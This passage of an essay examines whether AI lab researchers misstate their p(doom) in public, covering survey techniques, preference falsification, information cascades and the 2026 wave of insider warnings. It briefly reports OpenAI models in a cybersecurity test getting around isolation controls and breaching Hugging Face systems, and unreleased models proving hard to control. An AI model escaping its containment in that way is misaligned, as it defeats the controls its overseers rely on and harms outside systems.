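The average gap between stated and private estimates could be small even if shading were common. Suppose that a fifth of researchers believe 30% but say 15% when named, and the rest are honest. The average then falls by only 3 points, and detecting that would take almost 1,100 people per group. If another fifth shaded upward by 15 points, the average wouldn't change. The organisers should therefore compare the spread of answers in each group as well as the averages.

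*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. AI company employees could sign it by name or anonymously. On 28 July, when akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the signatory list, 867 people had signed by name and 267 anonymously. Almost a quarter of the signatories thus preferred not to be identified, even though the request was fairly mild and OpenAI's chief scientist signed by name. This suggests that many employees see some downside to speaking publicly. It is only weak evidence about shading, because the signatories chose for themselves whether to be anonymous and nobody asked them for a probability.

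### Hiding each person's answer

Some survey methods protect respondents even from the person who reads the answers. Stanley Warner introduced the oldest, randomised response, in 1965. Each respondent uses a spinner that only they can see. It lands on "My p(doom) is above 25%" 70% of the time and "My p(doom) is 25% or below" 30% of the time. The respondent answers "true" or "false" without revealing which statement came up, so a "true" doesn't establish whether their p(doom) is above 25%.

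The survey team can still work out the overall share. If a proportion π of respondents are above 25%, the proportion who say "true" will be:

0.7π + 0.3(1 − π)

If 46% say "true", then π, the share of people whose private p(doom) is above 25%, is 40%. The team also asks a comparable group directly whether their p(doom) is above 25%. If only 25% of that group say yes, people are probably shading downward, and if 55% do, they are probably shading upward.

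The spinner protects privacy but adds noise, so the team in this example needs about six and a half times as many people as it would for an equally precise estimate from honest answers to a direct question. Respondents also have to understand the procedure and follow it. Someone anxious enough may say "false" whatever the spinner shows.

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive belief without requiring anyone to say that they hold it. One random group sees four harmless statements, such as "I reviewed a conference paper this year", and each person reports only how many are true of them. Another group sees the same four plus "My p(doom) is above 25%". If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.5, about 40% of people have a p(doom) above 25%.

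According to *Hidden Topics* (2026), this arithmetic assumes that adding the sensitive statement does not change how people answer the others, and that people report their totals honestly. The method also fails to hide the answer of anyone to whom all five statements apply, because a total of five shows that the sensitive one does. Good lists make this unlikely by including a harmless statement that is true of hardly anyone.

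List experiments also need large samples. If people's totals have a standard deviation of 1, detecting a 10-point difference between the list result and the directly stated share takes about 1,600 people per group, even before allowing for error in the direct question. *Hidden Topics* used list experiments on language models, which researchers can question thousands of times, but fewer human AI researchers are available to survey.

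Both methods estimate the share of people above some threshold, so an organiser who wanted the whole range of beliefs would have to repeat the exercise at several thresholds. Neither method prevents a respondent from deliberately skewing the result, since a campaigner with a p(doom) of 10% can still add one to the total.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward honesty without waiting for the outcome in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Respondents choose an answer and also predict what share of the others will choose each option. They earn more if their own answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The score for an answer is:

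ln(actual share / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions, and a separate score rewards accurate predictions. Suppose respondents predict that 15% of the group will say their p(doom) is above 25%, but 30% say so. Each person in that 30% scores ln(0.30/0.15), or about 0.69. Respondents predicted that 85% would say 25% or lower, but only 70% do, so each person in that 70% scores ln(0.70/0.85), or about −0.19.

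Prelec argues that this encourages honesty, rather than guessing which answer will win, because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. A researcher who finds the case for a high p(doom) convincing will expect more colleagues to find it convincing than a sceptic will. The sceptics' lower predictions pull down the group's average prediction, so the researcher expects the high answer to be more common than that average. A sceptic expects the same of the low answer. If everyone else is honest and the group is large, each person therefore does best by being honest too.

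To turn this into a test of shading, the organisers would offer the reward to a random half of respondents and pay the others a flat fee. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec did something similar with more than 2,000 academic psychologists in 2012, using donations to charity as the reward. With the truth-telling incentive, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, against 0.6% in the control group. Scientists seem to change sensitive answers when given a small incentive to be honest, although admitting fraud is very different from stating a probability.

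Prelec's argument also requires respondents to start from the same assumptions about the group and differ only in what they have since learned, which is doubtful here. A pessimist who feels alone might think that only 5% of colleagues share their view but that the group's average prediction is 15%. They would then expect a score of ln(0.05 / 0.15), or about −1.1, for telling the truth, and so have a reason to lie. A group of campaigners could also agree to give the same high answer and all profit from how common it turned out to be. Most importantly, a modest payment may not matter to somebody who thinks their number could affect government policy.

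### Following one person between audiences

Investigators could instead look for people who give one number on television and another in private. They would need pairs of statements about the same event, with the same deadline and conditions, made close enough together that the person is unlikely to have changed their mind. Someone who doesn't know which audience heard which statement should judge whether the two are comparable. Geoffrey Hinton's two figures would fail that check, because one was his independent impression and the other allowed for his colleagues' opinions.

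Private estimates rarely become public, and those that do are a biased sample, because people have more reason to leak a remark that contradicts the official line than one that agrees with it. Jacob Coxon's post about fearful executives, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced, illustrates the problem. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and was in a position to know, but he described words and feelings, not numbers, and didn't say how many senior people sounded the same in public and in private.

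A planned version would have much more statistical power, because asking each person twice removes most of the variation between people, which is why the named-versus-anonymous test needs such a large sample. If the correlation between a person's two answers is 0.8, about 80 people in total are enough to detect a 5-point gap, compared with almost 800 when each person answers once. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows that this is practical, since the organisers matched the before and after answers of 89 people without learning their names. But both answers were anonymous, so the study measured how the event changed opinions and could not detect shading.

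People asked twice tend to remember their first answer and repeat it, which would hide shading. Leaving a few months between the questions would help, but AI news in the meantime might change their minds. They may also not have a stable number to report. Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to rate their confidence in their estimates of different risk scenarios from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6, and the median was 2. Someone that unsure could honestly say 10% in March and 25% in June. The organisers would therefore have to compare the gap between public and private answers with the gap between two private answers given the same length of time apart.

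### Comparing words with costly choices

Resigning from an AI company is a bigger sacrifice than posting a number, so it should be better evidence of belief, but the decision also depends on what the person thinks resigning would achieve. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports Coxon's departure and also that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. The staff who stayed may be as sincere as Coxon. An employee with a p(doom) of 50% may stay because they think they can make the company safer, or because they expect someone less careful to replace them.

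A conditional promise to stop work is weaker evidence of a researcher's private estimate than a resignation. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers at the leading companies pledge to stop work if enough of their colleagues make the same pledge. This would address the worry that one resignation changes nothing. But signers risk little until the threshold is close, so someone who doubted the walkout would ever happen could sign just to raise alarm.

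Money is easier to interpret, provided that the sceptic pays in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, $100, which Yudkowsky agreed to repay as $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Suppose Yudkowsky discounted future payments at 4% a year after inflation, meaning that if the world were certain to survive, he would be indifferent between paying $100 now and $104 a year later. The deal was then worth making for the money only if he put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 above about 17%:

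1 − (100 × 1.04¹³) / 200 ≈ 0.17

On that assumption, the bet implies a minimum for his credence, but he could have accepted it at either 20% or 95%. One hundred dollars is also too little to rule out that he accepted for fun or to make a point. With larger stakes and a range of repayment terms, the same kind of contract could reveal upward shading, since a campaigner who says 60% but believes 5% would turn down terms that ought to look generous to someone who believed 60%. Refusing wouldn't prove dishonesty, because the person might be able to borrow more cheaply elsewhere or might dislike betting on such a subject.

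Everyday financial decisions are even weaker evidence. An AI researcher who keeps paying into a pension may seem not to believe in a high p(doom), but someone whose p(doom) is 50% still has a 50% chance of needing the pension. Keeping company shares is weaker evidence than that, because shares that pay out only if humanity survives do so when the owner can spend the money.

### Looking for drift

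A series of estimates from one person can be suspicious even without a private estimate to compare it with. Someone who updates rationally should not expect their own probability to rise or fall on average. If they expect it to average 30% next year, they already have reason to put it at 30% today.

Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a related test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero when the person is sure. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, because beliefs should move only in response to information, and information on average brings a person closer to certainty.

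Suppose a researcher says 10% to officials, 30% to activists, 10% to officials again, then 30%, then 10%. Each change contributes 0.2², or 0.04, so total movement is 0.16. Uncertainty starts and ends at 0.09, so it has not fallen. A pattern like this across many researchers would suggest that something other than evidence was moving their numbers.

A large change in one person's stated p(doom) would not be conclusive evidence that it differs from their private estimate, because the rule for how rational estimates change holds only on average. A rational person who starts at 20% can have as much as a one-in-four chance of reaching 80% at some point. We should therefore expect a few jumps among prominent researchers like that of Dan Hendrycks, whose p(doom) rose from about 20% to over 80% in around two years.

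The test can detect shading only if the shading changes over time. For instance, researchers who had been understating their p(doom) might raise their numbers as talk of extinction became more respectable, or campaigners might lower inflated ones to win over cautious politicians. But if a researcher believes 30% and says 15% every year, or a campaigner always says 60%, their stated estimates show no movement and no change in uncertainty.

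Ordinary news could produce the same trends. Researchers all see the same new AI models, so a surprising advance may raise hundreds of honest estimates at once. Augenblick and Rabin's test needs to average over many independent series of estimates, and 500 researchers reacting to the same surprise provide little more than one such series.

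## How shading can hide what a community believes

When a researcher shades their stated p(doom), their real view looks rarer in the community than it is, which gives others who hold it a little more reason to keep quiet. The economist Timur Kuran developed a theory of this effect in a 1987 article and a 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, whose cases include communist Eastern Europe and the Indian caste system. He used the term *preference falsification* for publicly expressing a view other than one's private one under social pressure. Kuran wrote mostly about preferences, but his theory applies in much the same way to beliefs.

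### Why each silence makes the next more likely

In Kuran's account, people deciding what to say in public care about what society will eventually decide, their own reputation, and the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves. Because one voice among thousands hardly changes the decision, in practice they weigh reputation against discomfort. They speak honestly when hiding their view would bother them more than other people's disapproval.

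How much disapproval people face for stating a high p(doom) depends on how many others have already done so. If everyone in a field says 10%, the first person to say 30% looks like a crank, while the tenth is seen as just another pessimist. Each person who believes 30% but says 10% therefore keeps it hard for the others who believe 30% to say so. Without anybody planning it, a whole field can end up repeating a number that few of its members believe.

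The assumption that one person's stated estimate hardly matters is more plausible for a junior engineer than for Geoffrey Hinton. A famous researcher may shade an estimate to influence a government rather than to fit in, and would then have reason to keep shading no matter how many colleagues gave their real estimates.

Kuran used the theory to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everybody, including many dissidents. Opposition to the communist governments had been widespread but hidden, so nobody could tell how little would bring it into the open. Once the governments had fallen, people who had supported them had reason to pretend they never had.

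### Ten worried researchers

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on one person. In his example, each of 100 people in a crowd joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. The same arithmetic applies to ten researchers who all believe p(doom) is 30% but say it is 10%. Each researcher has a threshold, which is the number of others who must switch to saying 30% before that researcher will. The ten thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9.

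The researcher with a threshold of 0 says 30% first. The one with a threshold of 1 then says it too, those two statements lead the one with a threshold of 2 to do the same, and eventually all ten say 30%.

Now suppose the second researcher moves to a company with a stricter press office, and their threshold rises from 1 to 2. The first researcher still speaks, but everybody else is waiting for at least two others to speak first, so nobody follows. The average stated estimate is 12% instead of 30%, although all ten still believe 30%.

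The arithmetic is the same for upward shading. Imagine ten employees of a safety organisation who all believe 5%. Nine of them say 30%, because a lower number might make colleagues doubt their commitment, and one says 5%. The average stated estimate is 27.5%. An outsider comparing the two groups would conclude that the second is far more worried than the first, although its members' real p(doom) is a sixth of the first group's.

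A small change can also set off a sudden wave of alarming statements, even if people haven't suddenly become more alarmed. If some piece of news lowers every threshold in the stalled group by one, two people now need only one other person to speak first, and all ten end up speaking.

This model is hard to apply to real people because nobody can see their thresholds in advance, and afterwards one can find thresholds to fit almost any sequence of statements. Granovetter's basic example also counts every speaker equally, but a chief executive who speaks up presumably reassures more employees than an intern does. A wave of statements shows concealment only if the speakers already held the views they stated.

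### From the July letter to Coxon's resignation

The events of 2026 looked very much like such a wave. In July, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Later that month, lab employees released *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about slowing AI development. More than 1,100 had signed it by 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and more than 1,300 by early September.

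The signatories wrote of a "real risk" that AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They gave no probability and did not mention extinction, so somebody with a p(doom) of 1% could have signed. The letter matters here mainly because others could see who had signed it. In a comment on the page that akrolsmir archived, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that the others know it. A worried employee who had felt alone could now see that Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta had signed.

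Scott Alexander expected the letter to have that effect inside the companies. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he wrote that employees now knew that favouring a slowdown was "executive-suite-approved". He also noticed that Amodei's name was missing when he first looked and appeared later the same day. Alexander guessed that either Amodei had waited or the organisers had left him out until publication, to avoid putting pressure on his staff. Either precaution would make sense only if someone thought employees might sign to please their boss.

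On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He had worked on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so he had helped make models more capable. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

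Within an hour and a half, Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

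Zeteo reported that others followed within a day. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called the fear "a common sentiment" among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability he would give to literal extinction, but thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes. Drake Thomas of Anthropic said he would give up his shares for a one per cent better chance of surviving. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

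Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares, as he explained in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from inflating Anthropic's valuation, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up the equity is good evidence that he believed what he said about the danger. It is much weaker evidence of what his superiors believed, because a sincere person can still misread colleagues or remember the frightened ones best.

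### Had they said it before?

Coxon's description of executives who soften their words in public is close to Kuran's definition of preference falsification. But the public agreement that followed could have come about in at least four ways. The table illustrates each with an invented lab employee.

| Explanation | What the employee believes, June → September | What the employee says, June → September |
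|---|---|---|
| Concealed belief comes out | 30% → 30% | 10% → 30% |
| An old statement finds a new audience | 30% → 30% | 30% → 30% |
| Concern really rises | 10% → 30% | 10% → 30% |
| Pressure to join in | 10% → 10% | 10% → 30% |

Three of the four employees say the same things, and only the one who was already saying 30% in June stands out. Earlier public statements can therefore rule out concealment but can't prove it.

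Hubinger's public statements are fairly convincing evidence that he did not shade his estimate. In August 2022 he posted a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, where his username is evhub. Answering questions in the comments, he said that he usually put existential risk from AI at about 80% (evhub, 2022). He thought that roughly four-fifths of this risk was of outcomes other than extinction, which leaves 16% for extinction, and he rounded that to about 20%. Four years later he put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. The two extinction figures are compatible, particularly since the older one had no deadline.

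If Hubinger hid anything in September, it was how bad he thought outcomes other than extinction were. Going from 80% to 10% divides the odds by 36, and the millions of people who saw only the 10% could not have known about the 80%. But he was replying to a post about AI killing everyone, so it was natural to give a number for extinction. He may also have become more optimistic since 2022.

In the same discussion, Paul Christiano objected when another commenter referred to "the commonly used 10% chance" of an existential catastrophe from AI this century. He said that this was not his view, and that he suspected it was not typical on those forums either. He put the total risk at perhaps 40%, with extinction accounting for about half of that. So although neither had been hiding their views, at least one reader of a specialist forum was wrong about what two of its best-known members believed,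 and found out by asking.

By the week of Coxon's resignation, Christiano had joined OpenAI's board. Axios reported that he wrote that without more robust alignment he expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently, and that "most people could die" if that happened. The statement doesn't give a probability, and it is about what happens if nobody improves alignment, which is a different question from the one he answered with figures of 40% and 46% before he joined the board. Those figures are still public, though a cynic could see the new statement as the careful wording that Coxon complained about.

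Amodei had given his 25% figure a year before Coxon resigned. Hinton told the BBC that week that a 10% chance of extinction was reasonable, but he had been saying 10–20% for years. Hubinger was also not the first named employee of a leading lab to give a number like his. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, which predates the episode, Krakovna put the chance of extinction at around 10% over the next 15 years.

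AI Impacts also spoke to a more pessimistic lab researcher, anonymously. In *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, this member of a major lab's alignment team put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future at 85%. Two people are too few to show that those with higher estimates hide their names, and Hubinger gave 80% under a username that everyone in the field could recognise.

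Old estimates would be less useful for the others who spoke up in September, because there are no new numbers to compare them with. The press quoted Coxon, Marks, Benton, Wang, Thomas and Turner without giving their own probabilities, and Wolfe said he didn't know his. Several of them also had jobs that already showed their concern. Turner pointed out that his day job had been to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone.

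Hubinger and his colleagues confirmed Coxon's claim that the fear was real, but nobody in those exchanges admitted to stating a lower number than they believed. Coxon also claimed that the same people had been toning down their fear for the press, and the evidence for that is still mostly his own word.

Wang's post was about how common the fear was among her peers, which an outsider can't learn from a list of famous people's estimates. If most lab employees never spoke publicly, their silence alone could have hidden how many were worried.

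### New attention, new fear or pressure to agree

In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated resignation or mass statement from the leading labs since 2023. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar warning, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million views in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days and had reached 169 million by 13 September.

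Lichtenberg thought the public had become more willing to listen, partly because many people had turned against data centres. In one poll, 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing. He also described what Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more plausible the more people hear it. This can happen to true and false claims alike, so 169 million views aren't evidence either way about whether Coxon was right.

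Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, reached a similar view through a different argument in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026). He compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and argued that the Hugging Face incident and AI's advances in mathematics had dried the ground. He thought Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group of lab employees shared Coxon's views, though he wasn't sure they were a majority.

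Lambert also pointed out that the reaction was not entirely spontaneous. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before posting, and Lambert suspected that Coxon had also told advocacy groups beforehand and asked them to spread the word. Lambert called this normal practice and "opportunistic media coordination", not a political campaign. If his suspicion was right, some of the early support is weak evidence that strangers felt freer to speak because Coxon had spoken.

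New attention can explain why so many people heard Hubinger, but not why a pretraining researcher resigned when he did. A real rise in concern is a plausible explanation for the timing. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* reports that Coxon told *Wired* that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach had helped spur him to speak out, though he stressed that the problem was broader. Sam Altman said the breach was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI had paused training afterwards. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years evaluating what AI can do, wrote under the July letter that the recent pace of progress had been a shock. If an employee's p(doom) rose from 10% to 30% in July, a stated figure of 10% in June would have been accurate.

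Some people doubted that the incidents should have changed anyone's mind. Alexander struggled to understand how Altman, who knew the arguments about AI risk, could be surprised by such a predictable event. Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practices might be the more attainable place to start. These doubts don't settle the question here, which is whether lab employees did become more worried.

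The July breach could have raised people's p(doom), but it could also have made a high p(doom) easier to admit. Before the breach, an employee who talked about AI escaping human control risked sounding like a science-fiction fan, whereas afterwards they could point to a news story. Separating the two effects would require anonymous estimates from the same employees before and after the breach.

Coxon's supporters have more reason to overlook pressure to join in than any other explanation. By the time Thomas posted, Anthropic's alignment science lead had already backed Coxon, so agreeing carried less risk inside the company than it had for Hubinger. That would make it easier for a frightened employee to speak, but also for an indifferent one to join in, and a colleague whose p(doom) was 1% might decide not to mention it at the time.

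Lambert gives some reason to take this seriously. He said his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic commonly agree that people at those companies, especially Anthropic, operate with "a religious energy", and he thought working in such a place would distort anyone's understanding of technical progress. Lambert himself considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, so he was likely to find the labs' mood strange anyway. The mood he describes also seems mostly sincere. Someone who comes to believe 30% because their colleagues do is stating their real credence when they say 30%. The people falsifying their beliefs, if there are any, would be colleagues who still believe 1% but act as if they agree.

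The anonymous signatures on the July letter are weak evidence against pressure to conform. Someone who signs to impress colleagues wants them to see the name, and almost a quarter of the early signatories hid theirs. Those who signed openly may still have felt pressure, and the letter provides no evidence about employees who disagreed and kept quiet. Wolfe's post is another hint, because someone trying hard to conform would probably not volunteer that he had no p(doom) number.

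For the best-known people, the record is mostly consistent with old views getting new attention. New fear probably played a part for Coxon and some of the letter's signatories. Concealment is most plausible among ordinary lab employees who had never given a public estimate, and pressure to agree would also be hardest to detect in that group.

### The unnamed employees of November

In late November, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI again told a journalist things they would not say under their own names. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

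Even if September had made it safe to talk, these people might still have wanted anonymity because they were discussing unreleased products, which a company has ordinary commercial reasons to keep secret. An employee may be willing to state a p(doom) on X but not to describe a confidential model. Believing that a model is too dangerous to release is also different from having a high p(doom). Someone can believe this because the model might help criminals break into hospitals, for example, and still have a p(doom) of 2%.

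The report is also evidence that concern was really rising, since its sources said recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers and the new models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. But it doesn't show how widespread the concern was, because two dozen people who agree to talk to a reporter are not a random sample of two large companies, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of them or most of them.

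The companies did not deny that there was a problem. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Anthropic also said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Several employees told Mills that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were. This seems to conflict with the statements from September, when Coxon described executives who were privately afraid and Marks wrote, as Nolan reported, that more senior employees are more concerned. Preference falsification could explain the difference, because executives who hide their fear well enough to calm the press may also convince their staff that they aren't afraid. But it is at least as likely that the two accounts describe different people. Coxon had said that staff at Anthropic understood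 the risks well while those at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

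## How shaded estimates spread as people learn from one another

When a lab employee who believes 30% says 10%, colleagues may take the 10% as evidence and lower their own sincere estimates. How far the effect spreads depends on how people learn from what others say, which economists have studied since the early 1990s.

### Two speakers can decide for everyone

In an *information cascade*, people follow earlier speakers regardless of their own evidence, so later statements add no information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that cascades can form even if everyone is rational and nobody cares about fitting in.

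In their model, people take turns choosing one of two options. Each person has a private signal, a piece of evidence that is more likely right than wrong, and can see what earlier people chose but not their signals. Suppose the people are AI researchers who start out thinking that high and low risk are equally likely. The risk is in fact high, each signal is right 70% of the time, and each researcher announces only "worried" or "not worried".

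The first researcher announces their own signal. If the second has the same signal, they say the same thing. If not, the two signals cancel out and the second researcher tosses a coin. The chances that the first two agree are therefore:

both "worried": 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595

both "not worried": 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195

Suppose both say "not worried" and the third researcher has a worrying signal. The third knows that the first had a reassuring signal and that the second probably did too, which outweighs one signal the other way, so the third also says "not worried". The fourth learns nothing from this, because the third would have said it anyway, and so faces the same choice. Everyone after that follows as well. If the first two disagree, which happens 21% of the time, their announcements cancel out and the third researcher is in the same position as the first. The chance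 that the group ends up in the wrong cascade is:

0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 0.25

Listening to colleagues barely improves on the 30% error rate of a researcher who ignores everybody else. If nine researchers revealed their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 10% of the time.

Now suppose that the first researcher hides a worrying signal 30% of the time, and nobody suspects it. The first announcement is then "not worried" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.51. The second researcher agrees with it 65% of the time, as before. The first two now disagree 25.2% of the time, after which the honest process starts afresh with its usual 24.7% chance of going wrong:

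0.51 × 0.65 + 0.252 × 0.247 ≈ 0.39

One person's occasional shading raised the chance of a wrong cascade from 25% to 39%, even though everyone else was honest. Upward shading has the same effect when the risk is low.

| First researcher | Wrong cascade if the risk is high | Wrong cascade if the risk is low |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 25% | 25% |
| Hides a worrying signal 30% of the time | 39% | 18% |
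| Hides a reassuring signal 30% of the time | 18% | 39% |

Shading helps when it points towards the truth, but the first researcher doesn't know which way that is. Averaged over the two possibilities, shading raises the chance of a wrong cascade from 25% to 29%.

Shading does damage because listeners take stated views at face value. If everyone knew that the first researcher sometimes hid worrying signals, a second researcher with a worrying signal would give less weight to a statement of "not worried" and follow their own evidence instead of tossing a coin. In the high-risk case, the chance of a wrong cascade would then be only about 21%.

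The group is wrong more often when the first speaker is famous. If the others think that the first researcher's signal is even slightly better than theirs, the second will follow the first instead of tossing a coin, and so will everyone else. When the risk is high, the whole group is then wrong about 30% of the time if the first researcher is honest, and about 51% of the time if they hide 30% of their worrying signals. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues note in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which limits this kind of influence. The organiser of a workshop on AI risk could ask Geoffrey Hinton for his p(doom) last.

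### Exact numbers reveal more

The classic cascade model depends heavily on restricting people to a few options, as the economist In Ho Lee showed in 1993. People who give a p(doom) can say much more than "worried" or "not worried". If they honestly report exact probabilities, each report reveals the evidence behind it, and the classic cascade should not form.

Now the same researchers, starting from 50%, state their estimates as numbers. The first has a reassuring signal and says 30%. The second also has a reassuring signal and says 16%. The third would say 30% after a worrying signal and 7% after a reassuring one, so the fourth can tell which signal the third had. Evidence keeps accumulating, and a large enough group will almost certainly get close to the truth.

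This is a good reason to doubt that a classic cascade explains the p(doom) figures of researchers who publish precise, honest numbers. But many public statements about AI risk are much coarser. Employees could either sign the July letter or not, and a phrase like "meaningful risk" could stand for almost any number.

Rounding can also bring cascades back. In the review by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people with 70% accurate signals can state only 0%, 50% or 100%. The first person believes either 30% or 70%, and says 50% because it is the nearest option to both. Nobody learns anything from that, so everyone after them says 50% too. Allowing five options instead of three removes more than half of the resulting error. But with signals that are only 51% accurate, even 49 options do no better than three, because each person's evidence is too weak to move them to the next number.

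People who give a p(doom) tend to choose figures such as 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Suppose five researchers each start at 10% and each find a different piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.3. Each now believes about 13% but rounds it to 10% when asked. Their combined evidence would support 29%, but nobody could learn that from the figures they state. Rounding would hide five pieces of reassuring evidence in the same way.

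Shading hides what people believe when it pulls different beliefs towards the same acceptable number. If researchers who believe 15%, 30% and 60% all say 10% to sound sensible, listeners can't tell who believes what. Campaigners who believe 5%, 15% and 30% but all say 50% hide just as much. If everyone instead divided their odds by the same factor, listeners could still tell who was more worried.

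Even when a speaker gives an exact and honest number, listeners can infer the speaker's evidence from it only if they know what the speaker had already heard. In the model they do know, because everyone speaks once, in a known order, and hears everything said before. But a researcher who hears three colleagues say 20% over lunch usually doesn't know whether they reached that figure separately or all got it from the same podcast.

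### Counting the same evidence more than once

Treating estimates that share a source as if they were independent is called *correlation neglect*, and it can greatly change a probability. Suppose a listener starts with a p(doom) of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and hears a report strong enough to triple the odds to 3 to 19, or 14%. If the listener instead hears that same report from three colleagues and treats each account as independent evidence, the odds triple three times and reach 27 to 19, or 59%.

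Reassuring reports work the same way. A report that cuts the odds of doom to a third of their previous value should lower a listener's estimate from 5% to 1.7%, but three copies of it would lower the estimate to 0.2% if the listener counted each as independent evidence.

Repetition also multiplies the effect of shading. Suppose the person who found the alarming evidence also started at 5% and now believes 14%, but shades the odds by the factor of 2.4 used in earlier examples. The table shows the estimate a trusting listener ends up with, which should be 14% in every row.

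| What the source states | Listener's p(doom) after one report | After three copies taken as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (honest) | 14% | 59% |
| 6% (shaded down) | 6% | 9% |
| 27% (shaded up) | 27% | 95% |

A listener who hears one shaded report ends up with odds that are wrong by a factor of 2.4. If the listener hears three copies and counts each as separate evidence, the gap between the odds from shaded reports and the odds from honest ones grows to a factor of 2.4³, or about 14. In this example the evidence was alarming, so double counting pushes the odds too high and downward shading cancels part of that error. If the evidence had been reassuring, upward shading would have cancelled part of it instead.

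The listeners then state estimates that others learn from. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve herding in rich-information settings*, studied people who assume that everyone before them acted only on private information. Suppose the first researcher in a line finds the evidence that triples the odds and says 14%, and the others have none. The second hears one report and also says 14%. The third treats the two reports as separate evidence, multiplies the odds by nine and says 32%. By the same reasoning, the fourth says 81% and the fifth says 99.7%.

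All five stated exact numbers and believed what they said, so Lee's objection does not protect them. Eyster and Rabin found that such people can become fully confident in a wrong answer, and that observing others can leave them worse off on average than ignoring them. Rational people would copy far less than people do in the classic model. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) explain that earlier imitation makes a crowd's behaviour "massively redundant" as evidence, and doubt that real people could fully correct for this.

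### What people do in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran the first well-known cascade experiment, published in 1997. They secretly chose one of two urns, one with two-thirds light balls and the other with two-thirds dark balls. Six students took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back, and announcing which urn they thought it was, with a cash reward for being right. In 56 rounds, the early announcements leaned far enough one way that a later student should have ignored their own ball. Cascades formed in 41 of those rounds, and some of them settled on the wrong urn.

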